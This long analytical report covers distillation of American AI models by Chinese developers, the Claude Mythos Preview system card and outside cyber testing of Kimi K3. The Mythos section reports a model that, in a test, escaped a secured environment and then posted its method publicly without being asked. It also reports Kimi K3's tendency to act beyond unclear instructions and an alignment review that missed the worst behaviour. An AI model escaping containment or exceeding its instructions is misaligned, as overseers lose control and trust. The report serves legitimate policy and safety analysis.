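Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, described their method in detail. They started with the base version of DeepSeek's V3 model and gave it questions in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program could check. The model attempted each question 16 times. For each attempt, the algorithm calculated an "advantage":

A = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation,

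where *r* is the reward for that attempt, and the mean and standard deviation are those of all 16 rewards. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and four of the 16 attempts are correct. The mean is then 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm makes the model more likely to produce the text of the correct attempts and less likely to produce the others, with a limit on how much one step can change. (The real reward also included marks for setting out the answer in the required format.)

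DeepSeek gave this first version, R1-Zero, no examples of good reasoning. Over 10,400 training steps, its AIME accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% when a vote among repeated attempts decided each answer. Both final figures are slightly higher than OpenAI's published figures for o1. R1-Zero's answers also became longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between Chinese and English. To make R1, DeepSeek added thousands of examples of readable reasoning and several more rounds of training. These changes barely affected the mathematics score but made the model much better at general requests.

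In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 beat o1 on five of 11 benchmarks, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*. The reasoning training cost about $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the base model. DeepSeek revealed the $294,000 figure in September 2025, when *Nature* published a revised version of its R1 paper that also covered the model's safety, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

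In this case, far more information about methods came out of China than went in. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that R1 might have inspired almost all the work on reinforcement learning in language models that year. DeepSeek was so open partly because its founder, Liang Wenfeng, wanted to prove to other Chinese engineers that domestic teams could manage "hardcore innovation", according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology.

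### Discovery or copying

After R1's release, Mark Chen, a senior research executive at OpenAI, wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. The dates support this. DeepSeek's researchers had published their algorithm in early 2024, months before OpenAI announced o1, and DeepSeek previewed a reasoning model on 20 November 2024, only 69 days after the announcement. It was probably already working on the model when o1 was announced. OpenAI's plots may have persuaded DeepSeek to commit more people and chips, but no public evidence shows how much difference they made.

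OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of copying, telling the *Financial Times* that it had proof of distillation, according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work*. Fortune (2025) noted that David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, spoke of "substantial evidence" but gave no details. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, instead credited open research, saying that DeepSeek had added new ideas to other people's published work.

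Chen's remark and the accusation may both be right, because a company can work out a training method for itself and still use a rival's outputs in its training data. DeepSeek's denials were fairly narrow. Guo and colleagues acknowledged that the web pages used to train the base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the base model might have picked up knowledge from them indirectly. They said they had not deliberately included such material in the final phase of that training. DeepSeek's researchers also told the journal's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. Neither statement rules out that DeepSeek used OpenAI's outputs for other purposes, such as teaching R1 to write well.

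There is a strong case that DeepSeek developed R1's reasoning independently. R1-Zero's training required only questions and a way to check the answers, and OpenAI had hidden the chains of thought that would have been most useful to copy. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who reviewed the R1 paper, could not be certain that DeepSeek had used no OpenAI examples, but told Scientific American that other laboratories' attempts to replicate the work suggested DeepSeek hadn't needed them.

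OpenAI's o1 gave others useful training data even though its reasoning was hidden. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 of its answers and translating them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes the project. The researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

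### Distillation on an industrial scale

Much better evidence of copying appeared in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). The company said three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek, based mainly on internet addresses and account data. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

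DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were under 1% of the total, but they were enough for an important part of training. Guo and colleagues used 66,000 pairs of responses and 106,000 safety prompts to train the two models that graded R1's answers to general questions. Anthropic said that DeepSeek had used Claude as a grader, and had also asked it to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer. In effect, DeepSeek was trying to reconstruct the kind of information that OpenAI had decided to hide in 2024.

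In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made broader accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of words that models process) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. The agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' strategy and thought the Chinese government likely knew about it.

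The advisory provides little information about the original R1. The agencies said DeepSeek had distilled 12 American models to train R1 and V3, but o1 is not among them, and most of the 12 came out after R1's release in January 2025. DeepSeek updated both models later that year, so the newer American models may have contributed to the updates. That does not explain all the dates, because the agencies placed the distillation between late 2024 and mid-2025 but listed GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025.

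The agencies made a more specific accusation against Moonshot, that it had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, its open-weight flagship. The two models launched only 37 days apart, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). If the accusation is right, Moonshot collected the data and trained on it within about five weeks, presumably in the last stages of K3's development.

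Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard way to develop AI when the US Commerce Department raised the matter at talks in Chengdu in July 2026, according to AsiaOne. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments. Distillation is not illegal, and American companies routinely use it on their own models. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to build competing models, so the dispute is more about fraudulent accounts and breach of contract than about distillation itself.

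People who follow the industry disagree about how much distillation has helped. A US official told Reuters that Washington regards it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Each side has an interest in its answer. Anthropic, for instance, supports export controls on chips and has argued that distillation makes them look less effective than they are. Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that Anthropic was calling for tighter controls by July 2026.

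The public evidence better fits the view that distillation was one factor among several. Anthropic and the agencies have shown that Chinese companies collected American models' outputs on a large scale, but not how much this improved any Chinese model. R1-Zero clearly made a large gain without a teacher model. For Kimi K3, rented American chips outside China were also crucial, according to reporting by The Information cited in Cornelißen's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). Still, developers would hardly run thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect outputs of little value, and the practice extends well beyond them. Reuters found more than 80 Chinese papers and patents on using American models' outputs in defence systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

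Rivals have other sources too. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) list smuggled computing power, purchased training environments (simulated tasks for reinforcement learning), espionage and researchers who return to China. They think distillation deserves particular attention because it may matter a great deal and is relatively easy to limit. In March 2026 Anthropic also accidentally exposed source files for Claude Code, its programming tool, through which a model reads files, runs commands and edits programs. The leak gave competitors information about how to build such a tool, but not about how to train the model inside it.

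### How far behind the Chinese models are

Estimates of the American lead depend heavily on the measure. In July 2026, just after Kimi K3 appeared, scaling01 compared two indexes that combine many benchmarks. Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, gives extra weight in its index to practical work with software tools and short coding tasks. Epoch AI, a research group, tries to estimate a model's general ability by accounting for each benchmark's difficulty.

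| What the estimate compares | Gap in months |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 and the nearest American models, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 |
| Chinese and American trend lines, Artificial Analysis index | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 and the nearest American models, Epoch AI index | 4.4–5.3 |
| Chinese and American trend lines, Epoch AI index | 6.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) and the first Chinese model to match it, on current trends | 11 |

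The first four rows compare current Chinese models with earlier American models of the same ability, and the last row is a forecast. The Epoch AI figures are the better guide to general ability, although K3's score was preliminary. All of these figures may understate the American lead, because American companies hold back some of their strongest models and spend longer on safety testing, which scaling01 thinks could add another month.

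The lead may now be growing. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. A source quoted in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times, attributed the delay partly to more effective American safeguards against distillation. A US rule that took effect on 19 November also restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres, and could push GLM-5.5 into 2027. Moonshot expects the gap between its major models to grow from six months to at least 12 if it loses all overseas computing power, and Cornelißen notes that Kimi K4 would then not arrive until mid-2027.

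A company that releases a flagship model every six months has one that is three months old on average. If it releases one every 12 months, the average age is six months. Even if each new model is as close to the American frontier on its release day as before, the average lag grows by three months, and the lag just before a new release grows by six. Starting from a lag of about five months at release, Moonshot would be eight months behind on average under the old schedule and 11 under the new one. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the lag at up to nine months for Chinese models generally.

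Most of this expected delay comes from the chip rule. The only evidence that limits on distillation alone have slowed anyone down is one person's account of one model. Developers can also switch to distilling another company's models. Moonshot began to distil models from Google and Meta after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). Limits will therefore work much better if all the leading American companies adopt them.

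### What this implies for system cards

No one in these disputes has named a system card as a source of Chinese progress. OpenAI, and later Anthropic and the US agencies, complained about the use of model outputs. The agencies' recommendations concern suspicious accounts, altered responses and shared intelligence rather than publications. OpenAI also chose in 2024 to hide o1's chain of thought while publishing its system card. Chinese developers later tried to extract reasoning from Claude, which suggests that OpenAI chose well.

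If OpenAI had withheld the o1 system card, DeepSeek would still have had the launch post, the product, the interviews, years of published research and its own algorithm. It would have lacked the risk ratings and the more detailed safety results, none of which it needed to train R1. Withholding the card for a model that is on sale therefore seems to keep very little useful information from rivals.

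Still, a rival with limited money and computing power has to decide what to copy, and a card might help it choose. According to scaling01, one possible reason catching up is easier than leading is that the leaders show everyone else which direction to take. The US agencies said that Chinese companies try to distil the best capabilities of each American model, which requires some idea of what each model does best. American cards contain many comparisons of models' capabilities.

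The abilities that Chinese companies targeted make this less worrying. Anthropic listed reasoning, coding, data analysis, computer vision and the use of software tools, and the NSA, CISA and the FBI added legal work, creative writing, mathematics and customer service. Companies advertise all of these to customers. Neither list includes biology, chemistry or cyberattack, where a system card adds the most to what advertising already reveals. Rivals also don't seem to study the cards closely before they act. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A new card might have helped MiniMax decide what to ask, but the model's release was enough reason to switch.

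The lists cover only the campaigns that American companies detected, and a developer that wanted help with cyberattacks might have hidden its campaign more carefully. But a card would be of limited use to such a developer, because companies often run their dangerous-capability evaluations on "helpful-only" versions that they don't sell. A rival could read that a model is good at planning attacks and then find that the version on sale would not demonstrate it. The rival might still decide to develop the ability itself, having learned from the card that it was possible.

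Measures against distillation could also make system cards more important. Anthropic looks for many repetitive prompts focused on a narrow ability, and the agencies advise companies to subtly alter responses when they suspect distillation. An independent tester running a benchmark produces similar traffic. Unless companies give testers special access, some outside evaluations may become less reliable, and the public will depend more on the results developers publish.

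## The Claude Mythos Preview system card: a detailed report on a model rivals could not use

DeepSeek could try o1-preview as soon as OpenAI published its system card, so the card added little to what DeepSeek could learn from the model itself. Claude Mythos Preview is a better test of how much a card alone tells rivals. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a card of about 245 pages for the model, its most capable at the time, and announced that it would not put the model on general sale. It was the company's first card for a model that ordinary customers could not buy. Chinese developers could not query or distil the model, even through resellers, so they depended mostly on what Anthropic disclosed.

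Besides the card, rivals could read Anthropic's announcement, its technical blog post about the model's cyber abilities, its separate report on alignment risks and some leaked internal documents. A Chinese company that changed course after 7 April may therefore have been responding to something other than the card. Rivals also had to rely on these documents only briefly, because Anthropic released a later flagship, Claude Fable 5, in June.

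Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*. Anthropic committed $100 million in usage credits and planned to charge approved participants after that. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that attackers would value the model's ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws as much as defenders would. It adds that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require holding the model back.

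### What Anthropic disclosed

Here are some of the card's many benchmark scores, next to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier.

| Test | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 93.9% | 80.8% |
| SWE-bench Pro (a harder version) | 77.8% | 53.4% |
| USAMO 2026 (mathematical proofs) | 97.6% | 42.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 56.8% | 40.0% |
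| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 94.5% | 91.3% |
| CyberGym (reproducing known software flaws) | 83% | 67% |

Scores on some cyber tests had stopped being informative. Mythos Preview solved all 35 puzzles in one set from hacking competitions on each of ten attempts, and Anthropic said it would rely more on tests with real software. One such test used Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already fixed. Mythos Preview could turn four of the flaws into working exploits, while Opus 4.6 could do this with only one, unreliably.

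Outside testers found that the model could complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours, which no earlier model had done. But the simulated network had no active defenders. The model failed on another simulation, of an industrial control network, and found no new way to escape a properly configured and fully updated test environment. The testers treated these results as a lower bound because performance was still improving when the model reached the limit on how much text it could process.

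The alignment findings take up the largest part of the card. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model but said it probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk, because people give more capable models harder jobs and watch them less closely. The company knew of a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all of them with earlier versions of the model. In one test, a simulated user told the model to break out of a secured computer and send a message to the researcher. It did so, then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure public websites.

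Anthropic also described a failure in its precautions. Before it let staff use the model widely, it ran a 24-hour review for signs that the model might act against the company. The reviewers found no coherent hidden goals, and internal use began on 24 February. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, and Anthropic thought its test scenarios had been too short and artificial to reveal it.

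By contrast, the account of how Anthropic trained the model takes up less than two pages. The training data came from the public internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. Anthropic removed duplicates and filtered the data, then trained the model further to behave as the company wanted. These pages don't give the model's architecture, its number of parameters or the computing power used to train it, and most of what they contain would be true of any leading model.

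Anthropic was careful about small leaks too. The card includes an example of mistakes the model made when an employee asked it for a tutorial on adapting software from one kind of AI chip to another. Anthropic describes the errors but blacks out the technical details, including what its production models use.

### The jump in progress

The most competitively sensitive part of the card may be a few pages on how fast Anthropic's models were improving. The company used Epoch AI's method to combine results from hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks into one score per model. It then fitted two straight lines to its best models' scores over time, one before a chosen breakpoint and one after, and divided the later slope by the earlier one.

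The estimated acceleration depends heavily on where the break is placed. With the break at Opus 4.5, the rate of improvement rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of about 4.3. The higher figure depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview, and Anthropic warned that few benchmarks were hard enough to measure that model precisely. Still, every version of the calculation showed an acceleration.

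Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at two years of progress in one, so the company examined whether AI was speeding up its own research. It concluded that AI was not the cause of the advances it had seen. The evidence it called most direct was that people who worked on the advances said they had made them without much help from AI. This was also the evidence Anthropic could least support in public, because the details were "research-sensitive", but it gave outside reviewers more information.

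Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the pace of progress, because new ideas also need computing power for large experiments. Doubling the pace this way would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger. In a separate survey of 18 employees, only one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer.

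These pages showed rivals that a large jump was possible and that human researchers had made it. They also gave a faint hint about method, since a competitor could rule out self-improving AI as the explanation, but "human research" covers almost everything a laboratory does. The leaked documents gave a more specific clue. According to the Chinese technology account Cyber Zen Heart, Anthropic described a new tier of models in them as "larger than Opus". A rival that read both the pages and the leaked documents would still not know how much of the jump came from size and how much from new ideas.

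The card suggests that the self-reinforcing lead Amodei wrote about in 2025 had not begun at Anthropic by April 2026, which a competitor could find encouraging. Anthropic was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

Nine days after the Mythos card, Anthropic published a card for Claude Opus 4.7 that gave more exact figures on this subject. Opus 4.7 was about one point above the old trend, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. The trend was rising by 13.6 points a year, so Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of it. Readers of the first card had to work this out from a chart.

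### Which parts a competitor could use

| What Anthropic disclosed | Kind of information | Value to a competitor |
|---|---|---|
| The model can find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself | Existence | High, but the announcement disclosed it too |
| Benchmark and cyber scores | Level | Some, as targets |
| A jump in progress that came from human research | Existence, with a hint of method | Some, as a reason to keep investing |
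| The effect of AI on Anthropic's own research | Level | Some, for judging how durable the lead is |
| Settings and software used in tests | Method, for testing and elicitation | Small |
| Incidents and failed precautions | Existence of dangers, and method for testing | High for safety, low for capability |
| Training data and process | Method | Almost none |

The test settings suggest that a rival could learn little about elicitation from the card. On a test of command-line tasks, correcting some faulty tasks and allowing four hours per task raised the score from 82% to 92.1%. On a web research test, Anthropic let the model use up to three million tokens and condensed the earlier text whenever it grew too long. Readers need these details to compare scores fairly, but most engineers who build AI agents already know about longer time limits and condensed text.

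The scores were more useful because a Chinese developer could use them to see how far behind it was. In the race models, this information is most dangerous when the gap is small, and here the gap was large, about 11 months on scaling01's projection. Anthropic could also test Chinese open-weight models at any time to check how close they were. If the Oxford model applies here, the Mythos card was a fairly safe case of one-sided disclosure.

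### Estimating the length of task Mythos could complete

Some readers tried to infer more about the model from its scores. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon". A 50% time horizon of six hours means the model succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person six hours. METR had published no figure for Mythos Preview when the card came out, so a commenter on an online forum estimated one from the SWE-bench Verified score.

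The estimate rests on two assumptions. One is that success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, along a curve of the same shape as for earlier models. The commenter's results imply roughly this curve:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^1.2),

where *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the 50% time horizon. If *h* is 6 hours, the model completes about 41% of eight-hour tasks. If *h* is 34 hours, it completes about 85% of them. The other assumption concerns the benchmark, whose problems range from quick fixes to long jobs. The commenter estimated how their lengths were distributed from the times at which programmers had saved their work, with a correction for breaks.

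Averaging the curve over all those lengths gives the overall score expected from a model with a given horizon. Reversing the calculation to estimate horizon from score gives about 6 hours for Opus 4.6, which scored 80.8%, and 34.4 hours for Mythos Preview, which scored 93.9%. A gain of 13 percentage points therefore corresponds to an almost sixfold increase in horizon.

The commenter had never published the method in full because nobody knows the highest score a model can reach on SWE-bench Verified. Some of the problems are faulty, so scores level off somewhere below 100%. Unless that ceiling is known, the commenter said, the derived horizons "could really be anything".

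We can see how serious this is by rebuilding the estimate with a spread of task lengths that reproduces both of the commenter's results.

| Assumption about the 93.9% score | Estimated horizon |
|---|---|
| Memorised answers added two points | About 23 hours |
| The score is accurate and every problem is solvable | About 34 hours |
| 3% of the problems are unsolvable | About 75 hours |
| 5% of the problems are unsolvable | More than 200 hours |

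Near the top of the scale, a small error in the benchmark has a huge effect on the answer. Mythos Preview could also have memorised some of the problems, since they come from public software projects. Anthropic tested for this by removing the problems its models were most likely to have seen. At the setting Anthropic chose, Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points, so memorisation doesn't explain most of the improvement. Another commenter pointed out that Opus 4.6 had been much better than Opus 4.5 in general but no better on this benchmark, which suggests that the benchmark is a poor guide to time horizons.

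Other methods gave different estimates. In *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, Donahue (2026) compared models' combined capability scores with METR's measurements and estimated a time horizon of 16 hours. In *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a statistical consultant estimated 40.3 hours from points read off Anthropic's progress chart. That post also explained that METR could not easily settle the matter because its longest task was 30 hours. METR did test Mythos Preview, but *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* notes that METR used a version from February or March, earlier than the one behind Anthropic's chart. UK AISI later found a substantial gap between the early and launch versions on some cyber tests.

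Estimates between 16 and 40 hours would not help a rival much with planning. They all put Mythos Preview well ahead of Opus 4.6, which was already obvious from the scores. A competitor with access to the model could have tested it on some long tasks.

### Reactions in China

Chinese commentators mostly believed Anthropic. ChinaTalk, which translated a selection of their responses, found grudging respect and few loud doubts about the model's abilities. Their reaction is a little surprising, because Amodei is known in China for his hostility to its government and some users call Claude "anti-China AI".

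GeekPark, a technology outlet for entrepreneurs, published a pseudonymous defence of how Anthropic had presented the model. The writer argued that defenders would act only if somebody disclosed the threat, but that releasing the capability itself could cause a chain of disasters. An anonymous Chinese security researcher told another outlet, X.PIN, that it made sense to let large companies check their own systems first. The researcher thought the real change was that attackers would need much less skill.

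Founder Park, a GeekPark subsidiary, was more pessimistic. It suggested that Anthropic might make more money by selling protection to approved companies than by selling access to everyone. If the best models were no longer sold to the public, laboratories that had fallen behind could not distil them and would find it harder to learn how they worked or solved problems. Founder Park also expected AI companies to become more secretive internally.

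This is useful evidence about the value of system cards. Founder Park was writing about a model with one of the longest cards ever published, and evidently did not see the card as a substitute for access. If Chinese developers could learn what they needed from such documents, they would worry less about flagship models being withdrawn from sale.

China-based analysts at IDC, a market research firm, also complained about exclusion. Glasswing partners could use Mythos to find flaws and share the fixes, while Chinese security companies had to manage alone. The analysts noted that Chinese banks, energy companies, hospitals and government offices use much of the same open-source software in which Mythos had found serious flaws. They expected the technical gap to widen and Chinese systems to remain exposed for longer. (Chinese users can still install fixes to open-source software once its maintainers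 publish them, so the disadvantage is partly one of time.)

The passages that ChinaTalk translated discuss the decision to withhold the model, the price, the partners and the flaws described in the blog post, but none cites a test result from the card. Cyber Zen Heart did observe that Anthropic was telling everyone exactly how strong the model was while not letting them use it, but treated this as a commercial tactic that supported a higher price.

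Chinese policy may have begun to shift by the summer. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cites a Reuters report of 7 July that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. It also quotes Xi Jinping's call that month for risk warnings and emergency response systems for AI. But after the Mythos announcement, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and Moonshot later released Kimi K3, both without visible official scrutiny.

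Nothing in this account links the debate in Beijing to the system card rather than to the model's existence. Chinese companies and ministries rarely explain such decisions, so their silence is weak evidence that the card had no influence. Still, the announcement alone would have been enough to prompt either a race to match Mythos or a discussion about controlling a Chinese equivalent.

Four ChinaTalk writers also forecast what would happen when a Chinese laboratory built such a model. Three of them rated a Chinese version of Glasswing, with ministries and trusted companies getting access first, as the most likely outcome or tied for most likely. The fourth thought the government was more likely to keep the model secret. If the first three are right, China would follow Anthropic's example by restricting the release, but might not publish a safety report. Outsiders could then know less about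 the best Chinese models than they do now, when they can download and test them.

### Tang Jie's forecast

In June, Elon Musk guessed that a Chinese rival to Claude Fable 5 would arrive in "Probably Q1", and Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, replied that it "won't take that long", according to Tom's Hardware's *CEO of Chinese Anthropic rival tells Elon Musk*. Tang named neither Mythos nor a date. ChinaTalk nevertheless reports that he told Musk China would have a model on par with Mythos before the end of the year. Shen, reporting for the South China Morning Post, also took the reply to mean by the end of 2026, but for a match for Fable 5.

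By then the Chinese model GLM-5.2 could already match Mythos on cybersecurity tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Mirchandani (2026) in *Chinese AI lab says it can match Anthropic's all-poweful Claude Mythos*. Its developer, Z.ai, had no official access to Mythos, so any comparison had to use Anthropic's published results or the help of someone who could run both models. This shows that a rival can use a system card's famous scores to advertise its own model.

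Kimi K3 came closer in general ability in July, and sooner than expected. Amodei had not thought a Chinese laboratory would approach the best American models for another six months, according to Fortune (2026). Even on the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish, however, K3 beat Fable 5 on only 12, as scaling01 reported. (K3's cyber ability is a separate question, which outside testers have examined.)

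No Chinese model seems to have matched Mythos Preview in all areas by early December 2026, eight months after the card. Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. A match would have come in early November at the average lag and would come in June 2027 at the longest. The 11-month projection implies March 2027, close to Musk's guess. Tang's deadline is still a few weeks away, but Z.ai's next flagship has already missed its planned November date.

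Two other recent estimates are compatible, although they seem to disagree about whether China is catching up. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the performance gap at about 3% in October, the smallest on record. Seven weeks later, Ahmed warned of a lag of up to nine months. The first figure measures scores and the second measures time, and as the SWE-bench example shows, a few points near the top of a test can represent a large difference in ability.

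The system card will probably have little effect on when a Chinese developer first matches Mythos Preview. A laboratory would need computing power, data and research ideas to reproduce the model, and the card provides none of these.

### The benefit to defenders and governments

Glasswing's partners benefited mainly from the model, but the card contained an important warning for them not to let Mythos Preview act unsupervised where a reckless action would be hard to reverse. Defenders outside the programme learned from the card that the model could attack small, poorly protected networks alone but had failed against some better-protected targets. That gave them a good reason to install updates and monitor their systems. They still needed the details of specific flaws, which Anthropic and its partners handled separately.

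Some governments also had a better source than the card, because Anthropic gave the model to government testers before the launch. The card was more valuable to governments without that access, and to legislators and researchers who wanted to check the company's reasoning. It showed, for instance, that Anthropic judged catastrophic risk to be low but increasingly based that judgment on staff opinion, because many of the formal tests had become too easy for the model. The company also reported finding mistakes late in the process that could have led it to underestimate the model.

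Other developers, including Chinese ones, could learn from the account of internal use. Anthropic's experience suggests that the danger from a model this strong begins when employees first connect it to the company's own computers, rather than when the company releases the weights, as a laboratory might assume. It also suggests that a one-day check beforehand can miss the worst behaviour.

If Anthropic had published only the announcement and the blog post, rivals would still have known that the model existed and what it could do to software. They would have had fewer scores to aim at and no analysis of Anthropic's rate of progress, but the public would not have learned about the incidents, the failed precautions or the reasoning behind the risk judgements. Publishing the full system card therefore seems better, except perhaps for the pages on progress, which are about the race itself and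 which hardly any defender needs. Anthropic could have shown those pages only to governments and outside reviewers, as it did with the details of the research advance.

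## Kimi K3: how outsiders tested a model released without safety results

Anthropic described Mythos Preview in detail but let few people use it. Three months later, the Beijing company Moonshot AI did nearly the opposite when it put Kimi K3 on sale on 16 July 2026 without publishing any results from dangerous-capability evaluations. UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of the model's cyber abilities on 23 July, and Moonshot released the weights and a technical report on 27 July. The case against one-sided disclosure assumes that a rival publishes nothing comparable to an American system card. K3 is a good test of how much that matters, because outsiders learned a great deal about it that Moonshot had not reported.

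### What Moonshot published about safety

Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives 35 benchmark results and three limitations. One limitation, "excessive proactiveness", concerns safety. Moonshot warned that because it had trained K3 on long, difficult tasks, the model might make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions were unclear. It advised customers who wanted firm boundaries to write them into the model's instructions, but did not say how often the problem occurred.

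Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card, published with the weights, gives refusal figures only for American models, not for K3. The figures come from one of Moonshot's own coding benchmarks, which includes cybersecurity tasks. Out of 80 tasks, GPT-5.5 refused three, GPT-5.6 Sol triggered its cyber safeguards on ten, and Claude Fable 5 refused one and passed 13 to a weaker model.

Kimi K3's 47-page technical report includes a cyber evaluation, according to Diogenes's research notes, *Kimi K3*. The newsletter ArXivIQ's summary of the report, also titled *Kimi K3*, says the model found 16 previously unknown flaws in open-source software but was much worse at turning flaws into attacks. On tasks that required it to gain higher privileges through an operating system's kernel, it failed to produce a working exploit 75% of the time. Sometimes it had all the parts of an attack but could not combine them,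 and sometimes it submitted an answer without checking that it worked.

Moonshot published no safety results when it launched Kimi K3, but it published results for one danger when it released the weights. Neither summary of the report mentions tests for biological or chemical weapons, or for the model acting outside human control. Moonshot still disclosed more than most Chinese developers do, since SemiAnalysis found published safety results for under 4% of the releases it counted.

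### The joint assessment

UK AISI / CAISI (2026) used two tests, one of which was ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University. In each task, a model receives a known flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and tries to build an attack from it. The 41 flaws are all more recent than 2023. The model gets partial credit for steps that range from reaching the flawed code and crashing the program to running code of the attacker's choice, which amounts to taking over the target. TechInformed counts 16 graded capabilities. A score of 32% therefore doesn't mean that K3 succeeded on a third of the tasks.

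The other test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated corporate network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with a foothold in the network, then has to steal passwords, move between machines, tamper with the company's software supply chain and finally extract data. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading US models | GLM-5.2 |
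|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 76.2% | 24.4% |
| Flaws that led to full code execution | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average | 0 of 41 |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 | 11 of 32 |
| Completed network attacks | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two | Not reported |

(The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the ExploitBench scores to one decimal place.)

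K3 was clearly behind the best American models, and some of these numbers understate the gap. The later steps of the network attack require longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so a model that reaches step 17 has done less than half the work.

K3's score of zero does not rule out some ability to exploit these flaws, because a model with a 7% chance of success on each would still fail on all 41 about one time in 20. Moonshot's own evaluation also implies that K3 produced working exploits on a quarter of the kernel tasks, and tested whether the model could find new flaws, which ExploitBench does not. Someone who read only the governments' assessment would therefore underestimate the model. This supports asking developers to publish their results even when outsiders can run their own tests.

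The single completed attack matters because an attacker can try again. If each attempt has a one in ten chance of success, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success, and 22 attempts give about 90%. At Moonshot's launch prices, an attempt that used all 100 million tokens, nearly all of them input, would cost between $60 and a few hundred dollars. But the simulation had no defenders, a route deliberately built into the network, and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a real network, repeated failures would give the owners many chances to notice the attacker.

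### The limits of the comparison

The institutes called their assessment preliminary. They said the way Moonshot hosted K3 limited them to a selective set of tests. They estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, so the estimate was less certain than those for other models. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, noted that the American models behind the 76.2% average were unnamed.

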